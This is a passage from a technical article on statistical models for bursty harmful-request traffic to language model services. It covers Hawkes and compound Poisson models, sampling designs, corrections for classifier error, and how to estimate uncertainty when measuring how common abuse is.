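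The quickest way to fit the model is to choose the *k* that reproduces the observed variance. The ten hourly counts from the dispersion test, nine between 3 and 7 and one of 55, have a mean of 10 and a variance of 251, which gives *k* = 0.41. Maximum likelihood, which picks the *k* that makes the observed counts most probable, gives about 1.2 and implies a variance of only 93. The model probably fits these counts badly, since two standard methods give estimates that differ by a factor of three.

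A negative binomial distribution with a single dispersion parameter *k* can't describe both steady background traffic and a rare large burst. With *k* at 0.41, it predicts that about 26% of hours have no harmful requests and only 20% have between 3 and 7. In the data, every hour has at least one, and nine out of ten have between 3 and 7.

The model also treats successive hours as independent, so a developer who adds up hourly forecasts to get a weekly one will underestimate the spread if bursts last several hours. A good fit wouldn't show that the rate varies, because requests that arrive in random batches, with sizes drawn from a logarithmic distribution, produce exactly the same distribution of counts. The negative binomial is still useful for generating artificial traffic. Zhang and colleagues use it for their small models, whose requests sometimes arrive in the same millisecond.

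### Campaigns that arrive at random

In a compound Poisson model, campaigns start independently at an average rate *c*, and each brings a random number of requests *X*. If unconnected users add Poisson background traffic at rate *b*, and each campaign is over within a day, the daily count has

$$\text{mean} = b + c\,E[X], \qquad \text{variance} = b + c\,E[X^2]$$

The variance depends on the square of the campaign size, so a few large campaigns matter far more than many small ones.

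A service might receive 1,000 background requests a day, plus campaigns of 40,000 requests that begin on average once every 20 days. The mean is then 1,000 + 0.05 × 40,000 = 3,000 requests a day. The variance is 1,000 + 0.05 × 40,000², or about 80 million, so the standard deviation is about 8,900. A Poisson model with the same mean would give a standard deviation of 55.

Almost no day is close to the mean. About 95% of days have no new campaign and around 1,000 requests, and nearly all the others have around 41,000. Averaging over a month helps less than one might expect. A 30-day window contains 1.5 campaigns on average, and the Poisson distribution gives the chance of each number:

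| Campaigns in 30 days | Probability | Average requests per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 1,000 |
| 1 | 33% | 2,333 |
| 2 | 25% | 3,667 |
| 3 | 13% | 5,000 |
| 4 or more | 7% | 6,333 or more |

So there is a 22% chance that the month contains no campaign, in which case the measured rate would be a third of the true mean. The counts would usually still pass the dispersion test, and a Poisson calculation would put the rate at 1,000 a day, give or take 11. Even the closest possible estimate from a single month misses the true mean by 22%, because no whole number of campaigns produces an average of 3,000 a day.

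If each campaign ran for four days at 10,000 requests a day, the standard deviation of the daily counts would halve to about 4,500, but the 30-day total would vary almost as much as before because the busy days would be consecutive. Calculating the uncertainty of a monthly figure from the daily spread, as if the days were independent, would therefore underestimate it.

Fitting the model is simple when the developer has already grouped requests into campaigns. The campaign rate is the number of campaigns divided by the number of days, and the size of each campaign is in the logs. Without that grouping, the developer can estimate the background from a typical quiet day, then divide the excess variance by the excess mean to estimate the average campaign size. In the example, 80 million divided by 2,000 gives the correct average of 40,000 requests. This method overestimates the average when campaign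 sizes vary, because large campaigns count for more in the variance. If half the campaigns had 10,000 requests and half had 70,000, it would give 62,500 instead of 40,000.

The model fails when campaigns aren't independent, such as when several groups start using the same new jailbreak. It also requires the developer to correctly link accounts that belong to the same campaign. Suppose the developer mistakes each campaign of 40,000 requests for 40 separate campaigns of 1,000. The estimated mean stays at 3,000, but the estimated standard deviation falls from 8,900 to 1,400, understating the uncertainty by a factor of more than six.

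### When the largest campaigns dominate

Real campaigns differ greatly in size. The largest distillation campaign that Anthropic has reported was about a thousand times the size of the smallest. A heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large values are rare but not negligible, describes such sizes better than a fixed number does. The usual choice is the Pareto distribution:

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{x_{\min}}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

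A smaller *α* means a heavier tail. The variance is infinite if *α* is 2 or less, and the mean is also infinite if *α* is 1 or less.

With *α* = 1.25 and a minimum of 8,000 requests, the mean campaign size is still 40,000 requests, but the median is only about 13,900. The largest 1% of campaigns account for 40% of all campaign requests. If a campaign arrives every 20 days, one that large arrives about once in five and a half years, so an average calculated from a single year of data is usually too low.

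Measuring *α* first doesn't solve the problem. With about 18 campaigns in a year, the standard error of *α* is roughly 1.25/√18, or 0.29. The 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.8, which includes values for which the mean is infinite. If *α* were 1.1 instead of 1.5, the mean would be almost four times as large (88,000 instead of 24,000), while the median would rise only from 12,700 to 15,000.

The true mean campaign size is finite because no service can receive infinitely many requests. But it depends on how large a campaign could get before rate limits or bans stopped it, and the developer may never have seen a campaign reach that size. Reporting the median size and the largest campaign so far is therefore more honest than reporting a single mean with a narrow interval.

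### Hidden quiet and busy states

A Markov-modulated Poisson process switches at random between states, each with its own Poisson rate. In the two-state version, traffic is either quiet, with rate *λ<sub>q</sub>*, or busy, with rate *λ<sub>b</sub>*. It turns busy at rate *u* and quiet again at rate *v*, so quiet spells last 1/*u* on average and busy ones 1/*v*. The share of time in the busy state is *π* = *u*/(*u* + *v*), and

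$$\text{mean} = (1-\pi)\lambda_q + \pi\lambda_b, \qquad \text{index} = 1 + \frac{2\pi(1-\pi)(\lambda_b-\lambda_q)^2}{\text{mean} \times (u+v)}$$

where the index is the index of dispersion over a long window. With 4 requests an hour in quiet spells that average 98 hours and 450 an hour in busy spells that average two, the mean is about 13 an hour and the index is nearly 1,200. Doubling the length of both kinds of spell leaves the mean alone but roughly doubles the index.

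The logs don't record whether an hour was quiet or busy, so the fitting method has to infer it. Suppose requests arrive at an average of 4 an hour in the quiet state and 12 in the busy state, and the model currently gives a 5% chance that the next hour is busy. If 11 requests arrive, that count is 59 times as likely in a busy hour as in a quiet one, and Bayes' rule raises the chance to 76%. If 8 arrive, the chance rises only to 10%. The standard procedure makes this calculation for every hour, uses the results to re-estimate the rates and switching times, and repeats until the estimates stop changing much.

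In *LLM Inference Under Bursty Workload Distribution*, Katageri, Rani and Sengupta (2026) test scheduling software for language models on artificial traffic from a two-state model, which alternates between 50 and 120 requests a second. They wanted to control how bursty the traffic was and didn't fit the model to a production log, so their study doesn't show that real requests behave this way.

The main weakness is the assumption that a busy spell that has gone on for ten hours is as likely to end in the next hour as one that has just begun. A script with 900 prompts, for example, stops when it reaches the last one. The model also has no state for a campaign larger than any in the data. Adding states helps, but the number of parameters is the square of the number of states, so a model with four states has 16.

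### Requests that trigger more requests

In a Hawkes process, every event temporarily raises the rate of further events. That could describe a person who retries after a refusal, or a successful jailbreak that other people copy. The rate at time *t* is

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t_i < t} n\beta e^{-\beta(t - t_i)}$$

where *μ* is the rate of spontaneous requests and the *t<sub>i</sub>* are the times of earlier ones. The branching ratio *n* is the average number of further requests that each request triggers directly, and 1/*β* is the average delay before they arrive. Other shapes are possible, but this exponential decay is the most common.

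If *n* is below 1, a spontaneous request and all the requests it triggers, directly or indirectly, total 1/(1 − *n*) on average, by the same geometric series as for retries. The mean rate is therefore *μ*/(1 − *n*). The long-window index of dispersion is 1/(1 − *n*)². At *n* = 0.8, the average total is five requests and the index is 25.

Counts vary more in a Hawkes process than with retries, because one request can trigger several others, while a refusal leads to at most one retry. If the model refuses 90% of requests and people retry after 80% of refusals, each request has a 0.72 chance of leading to a retry. Retry chains then give a dispersion index of about 6, compared with 13 for a Hawkes process with *n* = 0.72. Ordinary retries can't produce an index in the hundreds unless some people retry far more persistently than in this example.

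Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, rearrange the formula for the index to estimate *n* from counts:

$$n \approx 1 - \sqrt{\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{variance}}}$$

The windows must be much longer than the delays between related events, or the estimate of *n* will be too low. There must also be enough windows to measure the variance. In simulations with *n* = 0.75, the estimate approached the true value as the windows grew longer, then became erratic when too few windows remained.

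The standard alternative is to maximise the likelihood, using the exact time of every event. This uses more of the data, but its estimates depend on the assumed shape of the decay and are sensitive to how a system records times. Hardiman and Bouchaud describe financial data in which the exchange had bundled events under one timestamp, and the best-scoring fit reflected little more than the bundling. A developer whose servers write logs in batches could have the same problem.

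The ten hourly counts are roughly compatible with all four models:

| Model | Parameters that match the counts | Where the requests come from |
|---|---|---|
| Negative binomial | Mean 10, *k* = 0.41 | Rates differ between hours |
| Compound Poisson | 5 background requests an hour, and a campaign of 50 every ten hours | Half from campaigns |
| Markov-modulated Poisson | 5 an hour when quiet and 55 when busy, busy one hour in ten | 55% from busy hours |
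| Hawkes | 2 spontaneous requests an hour, *n* = 0.8 | 80% triggered by earlier requests |

How the developer should respond depends on which model is right. Under the compound Poisson model, the developer could halve the traffic by stopping the campaigns, while under the Hawkes model, preventing one spontaneous request would prevent four more.

### Shared triggers that look like self-excitation

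In a Hawkes model with a constant *μ*, bursts can come only from requests triggering other requests. A developer using this model would therefore attribute the surge after a jailbreak appears on a forum to self-excitation, even though the readers weren't reacting to each other's requests. In the compound Poisson example, no request triggers another, but the index is about 26,700, so the formula above gives *n* = 0.994. The developer would wrongly conclude that more than 99% of harmful requests were responses to earlier ones.

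*Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013) reports the same error in simulated data. The true process was Poisson with a rate that shifted between regimes, so *n* was zero. The fitted value was still close to 1, and a standard check on the fit didn't reject the Hawkes model. Similarly, *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) points out that both Hawkes processes and Cox processes (Poisson processes whose rate is itself random) can reproduce the way busy periods of cyber incidents follow one another.

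One remedy is to add the outside events to the model. *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet, 2023) does this for the 2,528 attacks from 2021 in Hackmageddon, a public database of cyberattacks. The estimate of *n* was 0.61 when the model ignored outside events. When the model let the publication of software vulnerabilities raise the attack rate, the estimate fell to 0.56 with a short list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, and to 0.36 with the much larger US National Vulnerability Database. In a simulation with a true *n* of 0.71, the estimate was 1.04 without the outside events and 0.69 with them.

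The drop to 0.36 doesn't prove that vulnerabilities caused the attacks. If people mostly publish vulnerabilities and record attacks on working days, that shared weekly cycle would produce some of the same effect. For a language model, the equivalent outside events would be product launches, news stories and posts that share jailbreaks. The developer can include only the events it knows about.

The timing of requests can also help distinguish triggered requests from outside arrivals. Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, explains that triggered events follow their causes at characteristic delays, while outside arrivals are independent of earlier events. He simulated a fivefold surge in outside arrivals with *n* fixed at 0.65. When self-excitation was the only explanation allowed, the fit wrongly identified an episode with *n* above 1 in 2.5% of cases. Allowing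 an outside surge as an alternative, and selecting between the two with a score that penalises extra parameters, reduced false alarms to 0.5%, but it also reduced the share of genuine episodes detected from 78% to 71%.

These good results depend on knowing the typical delay. When Sornette assumed a delay twice as long as the true one, false alarms rose from 4% to 34% in a version of the test without the outside-surge option. Estimating the delay from the data brought false alarms back to 4%, but the method then found only 65% of genuine episodes. Epidemiologists can measure the delay in disease outbreaks by tracing contacts, but harmful requests may not have one typical delay, since a script retries within a second and a person may come back the next day.

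Sornette also shows that an average *n* can hide a short period of rapid growth. When *n* is above 1, a process grows exponentially but still produces a finite number of events in any finite period, so a jailbreak could spread this way for an evening and then die out. In simulations where *n* rose temporarily from 0.65 to 1.35, a model with constant *n* typically estimated it at 0.96, while the true average over time was 0.79.

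### What attack data show

Developers' published figures on harmful requests are too coarse for fitting any of these models, so the nearest evidence comes from computer security. Computer security researchers have moved from Poisson models to Hawkes and epidemic models, according to *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (2026).

Some of the most detailed data come from honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users, so researchers can treat every connection as an attack. In *Characterizing Honeypot-Captured Cyber Attacks*, Zhan, Xu and Xu (2016) analysed hourly attacks on 166 internet addresses over five separate periods totalling 220 days in 2010 and 2011. Dividing their variances by their means gives an index of dispersion between about 3,600 and 13,000. The gaps between attacks didn't follow an exponential distribution for any address, so a constant-rate Poisson process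 didn't fit any of them.

Attacks on the whole network showed long-range dependence in four of the five periods, and about 70% of the series for single addresses showed it too. In such a series, the correlation between hourly counts fades as a power of the time between them, much more slowly than exponentially. If hourly counts were independent, 100 times as much data would make their average ten times as precise. With fairly strong long-range dependence, where the correlation fades as the time gap to the power −0.4, the same increase in data makes the average only 2.5 times as precise.

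None of the four models produces this in its simplest form. The negative binomial has no memory, and the memory of a two-state process or a Hawkes process with exponential decay fades too quickly. A Hawkes process with slower decay and *n* close to 1 can produce it, as can campaigns with heavy-tailed durations.

Sudden shifts in the rate can also mimic long-range dependence. Zhan and colleagues tested for this and rejected one of the five periods. That period included an hour with 196,210 attacks, mostly attempts to guess passwords.

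They then looked for the cause by counting only the first attack from each attacker on each address. Long-range dependence remained in 575 of the 830 series, compared with 576 before, so repeat attacks by the same attacker probably didn't cause it. This doesn't rule out campaigns, because if one group attacks from thousands of computers, each computer still counts as a new attacker.

Evidence of extremely heavy tails was limited. Among 2,880 series for individual services on those machines, the fitted distribution had infinite variance in 59 cases and an infinite mean in one. Fifty of the 59 came from one 18-day period. These figures describe hourly attack counts, not campaign sizes.

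Zhan and colleagues also tested forecasts from FARIMA, a time-series model with long memory, and ARMA, which has only short memory. They fitted the models to the first half of each period and predicted the rest, updating the fit as each new hour of data arrived. The errors below are the sum of the absolute errors divided by the total number of attacks.

| Period | Long-range dependence | FARIMA, 1 hour ahead | ARMA, 1 hour ahead | FARIMA, 10 hours ahead |
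|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Yes | 18% | 45% | 87% |
| II | Yes | 22% | 36% | 102% |
| III | No | 30% | 27% | 100% |
| IV | Yes | 55% | 53% | 65% |
| V | Yes | 52% | 53% | 98% |

Modeling long memory with FARIMA clearly improved forecasts in two of the four periods that showed long memory. It was of little use for forecasts ten hours ahead. In three periods its error was about 100%, the same as forecasting zero attacks in every hour.

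*Predicting Cyber Attack Rates with Extreme Values* (Zhan, Xu and Xu, 2016) analyzed the same data with a model that also lets the variance change over time. This model cut the one-hour errors in the first three periods to between 12% and 14% and did better than hidden Markov models, which are closely related to the Markov-modulated process. Periods IV and V remained hard to predict. Honeypots mostly catch automated scans of the internet, so harmful requests to a language model may be easier or harder to forecast than these attacks.

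### Comparing models on held-out periods

To compare models fairly, a developer should fit each one to earlier weeks and test it on later ones. Holding out random hours doesn't work, because hours from the same burst would end up in both the fitting data and the test data, making every model look better than it is. The test should also use the quantity the developer needs to forecast, such as monthly totals, because a model can predict the next hour well and still get the monthly total wrong.

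The choice of error measure can change which model ranks best. In the compound Poisson example, a forecast of 1,000 requests every day has an average absolute error of about 2,000, while a forecast of the true mean, 3,000, has an error of about 3,800. Ranking models by absolute error, as in the honeypot study, would therefore favour one that ignores campaigns. Squared error would favour the correct mean, but a single campaign could account for most of the total error.

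A better score is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the observed count. A Poisson model with a mean of 10 and the negative binomial with the same mean and *k* = 0.41 both assign a 4% probability to an hour with 5 requests. For an hour with 55, the probability is about 1 in 800 under the negative binomial and less than 1 in 10<sup>22</sup> under the Poisson model, so one burst is enough to distinguish the two models.

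However, the held-out period has to contain some bursts. In the compound Poisson example, a plain Poisson model with a rate of 1,000 would score best in any month without a campaign.

A single held-out total is weak evidence for choosing between models, as the Hackmageddon study shows. Boumezoued and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of 2022 and compared them with the 2,649 attacks recorded that year. The fit without outside events implies a mean of about 2,530. The recorded total is about 0.9 standard deviations above that mean under the Hawkes model and 2.3 under a Poisson model, which favours Hawkes. But attacks in the database had risen every year since 2018, so ordinary growth could explain the excess just as well.

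Another check used the timing of individual attacks. If a model's rate is correct, adding up that rate between one event and the next should give values that follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The version with the National Vulnerability Database passed this test (*p* = 0.17), and the version with the short list of exploited vulnerabilities barely passed (*p* = 0.051). Passing is weak evidence that a model is right, because the wrong model passed a similar check on the regime-switching data from 2013. A developer can get stronger evidence by reading a sample of requests from each burst and checking whether they came from one campaign, from retries or from people who had seen the same post.

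## How should traffic be sampled, and how uncertain is the result?

A developer can estimate what share of last month's requests were harmful by drawing requests at random from the whole month's log and having people label them. With this method, the error of the estimate follows the ordinary binomial formula, however bursty the traffic was. Bursts add uncertainty when the developer samples whole accounts or hours instead, or when it uses one month's figure to predict another's.

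### Random requests from a finished log

A finished log contains a fixed number of harmful requests. Every random draw has the same chance *p* of landing on one of them, whoever sent it and whenever it arrived. With *n* draws, the standard error of the estimated share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

On the invented day, 1,000 of 1,000,000 requests were harmful, and one actor sent 900 of them in two hours. A random sample of 100,000 requests would contain about 100 harmful ones, and about 95% of such samples would give an estimated harmful share between 0.08% and 0.12%. The range would be the same if 1,000 unconnected people had each sent one harmful request.

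To measure how often its models misbehave, OpenAI sampled user messages uniformly from ChatGPT conversations and graded the replies. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) reports harassment in 63.4 of every 100,000 replies by GPT-5.4 Thinking over two weeks. With a sample of about 700,000, the binomial margin of error is about ±6 per 100,000.

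A random sample describes only the traffic it comes from. Williams and colleagues left out API traffic, ChatGPT Enterprise, Temporary Chats, conversations with attachments and users who hadn't agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve models. A count of harmful requests with the same exclusions could miss a lot, because an attacker with a script would probably use the API. A count could also miss many harmful requests if the service doesn't log the ones its filters block.

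### Sampling whole accounts

Sampling whole accounts can help a reviewer spot harm that isn't visible in any single request, but it makes the estimate less precise than sampling individual requests. Suppose the developer draws 5,000 of the invented day's 50,000 accounts and reads all their requests. It still expects to read about 100,000 requests and find about 100 harmful ones. But the number it finds now depends mostly on how many of the large actor's 30 accounts are in the sample, because each adds 30 harmful requests. The standard error of the count rises from about 9.5 to 49, so the variance is 27 times as large.

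That factor of 27 is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate, compared with a simple random sample of equal size. For clusters of equal size, it is

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here *m* is the number of requests per cluster and *ρ* is the intracluster correlation. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015) describes *ρ* as the proportion of variance due to differences between clusters. At *ρ* = 0, requests from the same account are no more alike than any others. At *ρ* = 1, they are either all harmful or all harmless, so reading a second one adds no information.

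The effective sample size is the sample size divided by the design effect. With 99 requests from each account and *ρ* = 0.5, the design effect is 50, so 100,000 labelled requests give an estimate only as precise as 2,000 random ones would.

Real accounts differ in size, and putting the mean size into the formula makes the design effect too small. Rutterford and colleagues give a version for unequal clusters, where *m̄* is the mean size and CV is the standard deviation of the sizes divided by their mean:

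$$1 + \left[(\text{CV}^2 + 1)\,\bar{m} - 1\right]\rho$$

The term (CV² + 1)*m̄* is the average size of the account that a randomly chosen request comes from, which is larger than the average account size when accounts vary in size. Suppose 90 accounts send 10 requests each and 10 accounts send 900 each. The mean is 99 requests per account, but a randomly chosen request comes from an account with 819 requests on average. With *ρ* at 0.5, the design effect is 410, whereas the equal-cluster formula gives 50. On the invented day, the average account sent 20 requests, so the equal-cluster formula could not have given a design effect of 27, because its result cannot exceed the average account size.

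The accounts that send the most requests may also be the most harmful. Giving them less weight, as medical researchers can do with members of large clusters to reduce the design effect, would then make the estimate too low. It is better to draw requests at random and have the reviewer read the rest of each account for context, but count only the request that was drawn.

### Sampling random hours

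Inspecting traffic at random moments is worse still when bursts are short. If the developer reads every request from three random hours of the invented day, it has a 76% chance of missing both hours in which the large actor was active. It would estimate about 100 harmful requests for the day if it missed both hours, 3,700 if it included one, and 7,300 if it included both. The average over all possible samples is the correct 1,000, but no single sample gives an estimate close to that.

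Ten hours chosen at random from a month have less than a 3% chance of overlapping a particular two-hour burst that starts on the hour. If the developer instead read the same number of requests spread evenly over the month, the burst would appear in the sample in proportion to its size.

### When the sample contains no harmful requests

A sample with no harmful requests still sets an upper limit on the rate. The 95% upper bound is the share at which a sample of *n* requests would contain no harmful ones only 5% of the time:

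$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a random sample of 100,000 requests contains no harmful ones, the 95% upper bound on the harmful request rate is 0.003% for the period that the sample covers. Sheahan and Carroll use the same arithmetic in reverse, noting that a true rate of about 0.003% gives a 95% chance of at least one event in 100,000 samples. On a service with a billion requests a day, this bound allows for up to 30,000 harmful requests a day.

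If the 100,000 requests were collected by sampling whole accounts, with a design effect of 50, the effective sample is 2,000 and the bound rises to 0.15%. The developer can't calculate the design effect from this sample, because a sample without harmful requests contains no information about how they cluster. It has to estimate *ρ* from earlier data or assume the worst case, in which *ρ* is 1. In that case, with 99 requests per account, the effective sample is the number of accounts, about 1,010, and the bound is 0.3%.

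The bound also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful request they read. If they miss a fifth of them, the 0.003% becomes about 0.004%.

Finding unfamiliar kinds of harm requires a larger sample. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice any new type of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in the sample, and allowed for up to ten such types. With about 700,000 samples, this gave a detection threshold of 0.00286%, or roughly 20/*n* instead of 3/*n*. They add that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of one million.

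Social media companies face the same difficulty when they estimate prevalence, the share of views that go to content that breaks their rules. For very rare violations, Meta publishes only an upper limit. Its example for terrorist propaganda is 0.04% of views, the limit that a random sample of about 7,500 views would give if none contained any.

### Sampling suspicious requests more often

Random sampling wastes most of the reviewers' time on harmless requests. The remedy is to sample suspicious requests more often and then correct the estimate for the oversampling. Meta does this for some violations, sampling more heavily where it expects to find them.

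*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. An existing safety model gives each item a risk score *s*. The system then samples each item with probability proportional to its views multiplied by (*s<sup>γ</sup>* + *ε*). At *γ* = 0 the score has no effect, and higher values of *γ* concentrate the sample on risky items. The small constant *ε* gives every item some chance of selection. A language model labels the sample, and people check some of its labels.

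To apply this to requests, a developer can count each request as one view. If *π<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of drawing request *i*, and *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, the estimated share is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\sum_i y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_i 1/\pi_i}$$

A request that was ten times as likely as another to enter the sample counts a tenth as much. The score affects which requests people read, but not which ones are classified as harmful.

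The method has a limit, which a simplified version with two groups shows. Suppose the classifier gives a high score to 10,000 of the day's million requests, and 800 of those are harmful. The other 990,000 requests contain the remaining 200 harmful ones. The developer can afford to label 2,000 requests:

| Labels for high-scoring requests | Labels for the rest | Harmful requests found, on average | Standard error of the estimated total (true value 1,000) |
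|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 (simple random sample) | About 1,980 | 2 | 707 |
| 320 | 1,680 | 26 | 375 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 80 | 453 |
| 1,950 | 50 | 156 | 1,991 |

The best split gives about a sixth of the labels to the high-scoring requests and roughly halves the error. Giving them a larger share finds more harmful requests but makes the estimate worse. If only 50 labels go to the low-scoring group, each labeled request represents 19,800 requests, so a single harmful one among the 50 would make the estimate about 20 times too high. Usually none of the 50 is harmful, and the estimate is about 800.

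Dobi and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation of 300,000 items, of which 0.5% were violations. Raising *γ* from 0 to 1 narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%. At *γ* = 4, violations made up a fifth of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at *γ* = 1. On Pinterest's real traffic, weighting by score made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample, though precision probably improved by a smaller factor.

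The even split of 1,000 and 1,000 labels has a lower standard error than 2,000 random requests (453 against 707), although a common rule for unequal weights implies the opposite. *Developing the design of a continuous national health survey for New Zealand* applies this rule, which is by the statistician Leslie Kish. Under it, unequal weights multiply the variance by 1 plus the squared coefficient of variation of the weights, which gives the even split an effective sample of only about 1,020. The rule assumes that the weights are unrelated to the outcome, but here the large weights belong to requests that are almost never harmful.

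The rule can also miss a real loss of precision. When Dobi and colleagues simulated a risk score that had become much less accurate, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the intervals grew 63% wider while the effective sample size hardly changed. Dobi and colleagues therefore recommend also tracking the number of violations found.

### Correcting for classifier errors

If a developer has only a count of flags, it can correct the count using the classifier's sensitivity and specificity. Flags consist of harmful requests that the classifier caught and harmless ones that it got wrong. Solving for the harmful share gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

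$$p = \frac{\text{flagged share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

If the classifier flags 0.30% of requests, with 80% sensitivity and 99.8% specificity, the harmful share is 0.001/0.798, or 0.125%. More than half of the flags are false alarms. With 99.7% specificity, the classifier would flag 0.30% of requests even if none were harmful, so the estimate is zero. With 99.9% specificity, the estimate is 0.25%.

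The formula can also give a negative share. At 99.6% specificity, it would be −0.13%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero, but a negative value also suggests that the specificity is wrong or that chance has a large effect on the estimate.

Sensitivity affects the estimate much less than specificity does. With a sensitivity of 70% or 90% instead of 80%, the estimate changes from 0.125% to only 0.14% or 0.11%, respectively. Dobi and colleagues make the same point about rare violations, and plan their validation samples around the number of harmless items. With 10,000 hand-labelled harmless requests, a specificity of 99.8% still has a margin of about ±0.09 percentage points. The estimate of 0.125% then has a range of roughly 0.02% to 0.24%, before allowing for any other error. The developer would need about 190,000 labelled harmless requests to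 reduce the margin on specificity to ±0.02 points.

Checking the flags takes far less work. If people read 500 random flags and find that a third are correct, then about 0.10% of all requests are harmful and flagged. Dividing by the sensitivity of 80% again gives 0.125%, now with a margin of about ±0.016 points. This method doesn't require a separate estimate of specificity, but it still requires the sensitivity, which the developer can learn only by also looking for harmful requests among those the classifier didn't flag.

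No correction works when the classifier misses nearly all of the harm in question. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a language model that checked conversations with customer-facing agents and caught only about a fifth of known types of defect. The model flagged nothing in one set of conversations, and the paper points out that no formula can recover the true rate from zero flags.

The error rates must also come from similar traffic. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured how well one language model judged two other models' answers to biology questions. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the denominator of the formula, was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. In simulations with a large difference of this kind, using one set of error rates for both models gave a worse comparison than no correction at all. A larger calibration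 sample narrows the interval, but the estimate still depends on the assumption that the error rates carry over (*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, 2026).

### Errors shared by a whole campaign

The usual margins of error assume that the classifier makes its mistakes independently. If it has 80% sensitivity and a campaign sends 40,000 unrelated harmful requests, it should flag about 32,000, give or take 160. But if the requests are variants of one text, it may flag all 40,000 or none. Dividing by 0.8 to correct for missed requests then gives an estimate of 50,000 or zero instead of 40,000.

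These errors average out over many campaigns, but not over many requests from the same campaign. If the classifier has an 80% chance of recognising each campaign, ten campaigns of equal size leave a standard error of about 13 percentage points on the share it catches, whether each campaign sends a hundred requests or a million.

A single campaign can also distort the classifier's measured sensitivity. Suppose the classifier catches all 900 of the large actor's requests on the invented day, but only 50 of the 100 from unconnected people. Its sensitivity for the day is 95%. If the large actor leaves and the unconnected people send another 100 harmful requests the next day, the classifier again catches 50. Correcting that count for 95% sensitivity gives an estimate of 53 harmful requests, about half the true number. Attackers can make this worse by looking for wording that the classifier misses.

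False alarms also cluster. A harmless application might send the same wrongly flagged template 1,000 times among a million requests, which would raise the flagged share from 0.30% to 0.40% and double the estimate from 0.125% to 0.25%. The developer should therefore measure sensitivity and specificity separately for each large campaign or customer, and base the uncertainty for the remaining traffic on the number of actors, not requests.

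### How long to observe

Even a perfect count of last month's harmful requests would leave next month's count uncertain. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that an adjustment for clustering is justified when the population contains clusters that the sample doesn't. By that reasoning, a random sample of last month's requests needs no adjustment to describe that month, but it needs one to forecast next month, because next month's campaigns are clusters that aren't in the log.

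In OpenAI's data, misbehaviour rates can change quickly. Williams and colleagues found that, in the typical category, weekly rates varied more under a single model than they changed from that model to the next. They caution that OpenAI was also changing system prompts and other settings during those weeks. The rates also concern replies, not requests.

If daily counts are independent, the number of days needed for a given relative standard error is

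$$\text{days} = \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation}/\text{mean}}{\text{relative standard error}}\right)^2$$

In the compound Poisson example, harmful requests average 3,000 a day with a standard deviation of about 8,900, because a campaign of 40,000 requests arrives every 20 days on average. Estimating the daily mean with a relative standard error of 20% takes about 220 days of data, and reducing the error to 10% takes about 880. If requests followed a Poisson process with the same mean, the relative standard error would be under 2% after one day.

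The 220 days contain about 11 campaigns on average, and chance alone makes that number vary by about 3.3, or 30%. Campaigns supply two thirds of the harmful requests, so the total number of harmful requests varies by about 20%. Precision therefore depends on how many campaigns the developer has seen, and labelling more requests per day doesn't improve it. Over 220 days, the model, the policy and the attackers may all change.

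If each campaign is spread over four days, the standard deviation is about 4,500 and the formula gives only 56 days, which is too few because it ignores the correlation between consecutive days. Dobi and colleagues give the factor by which such correlation multiplies the variance of a seven-day average:

$$1 + 2\sum_{\ell=1}^{6}\left(1 - \frac{\ell}{7}\right)\rho_\ell$$

Here *ρ<sub>ℓ</sub>* is the correlation between counts *ℓ* days apart. For these four-day campaigns, the correlations are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 at one, two and three days, and zero after that. The factor is 3.3 for a week and approaches 4 for long periods. Multiplying 56 by 4 gives about 220 days again.

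### Intervals from resampled campaigns and weeks

The bootstrap calculates an interval without a formula for the variance. The developer draws a new data set from the old one, with replacement, so that some observations appear several times and others not at all. The developer then recalculates the estimate, repeats the process thousands of times and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Fiedler recommends that the unit the developer redraws should match the way the data arose.

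The choice of whether to resample requests or days can matter more than anything else in the calculation. Suppose the true mean is 3,000 harmful requests a day, and a 90-day record contains four one-day campaigns of 40,000 requests each, plus 1,000 other harmful requests a day. The recorded average is about 2,800 a day. Redrawing individual requests, with the total varying as a Poisson count, gives a range of about ±11 around that average. Redrawing whole days gives a range of roughly 1,400 to 4,600, because a redrawn record usually contains between one and eight campaign days. The wider range includes the true mean, which is far outside the narrow one.

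If those campaigns lasted four days each, redrawing single days would treat four campaigns as 16 separate events and make the interval about half as wide as it should be. The developer should instead redraw blocks of consecutive days that are longer than most campaigns. Two-week blocks would keep most four-day campaigns whole, but a 90-day record contains only six such blocks, too few for a reliable interval. If the developer has already linked requests into campaigns, it can redraw whole campaigns, let their number vary, and keep unconnected users separate.

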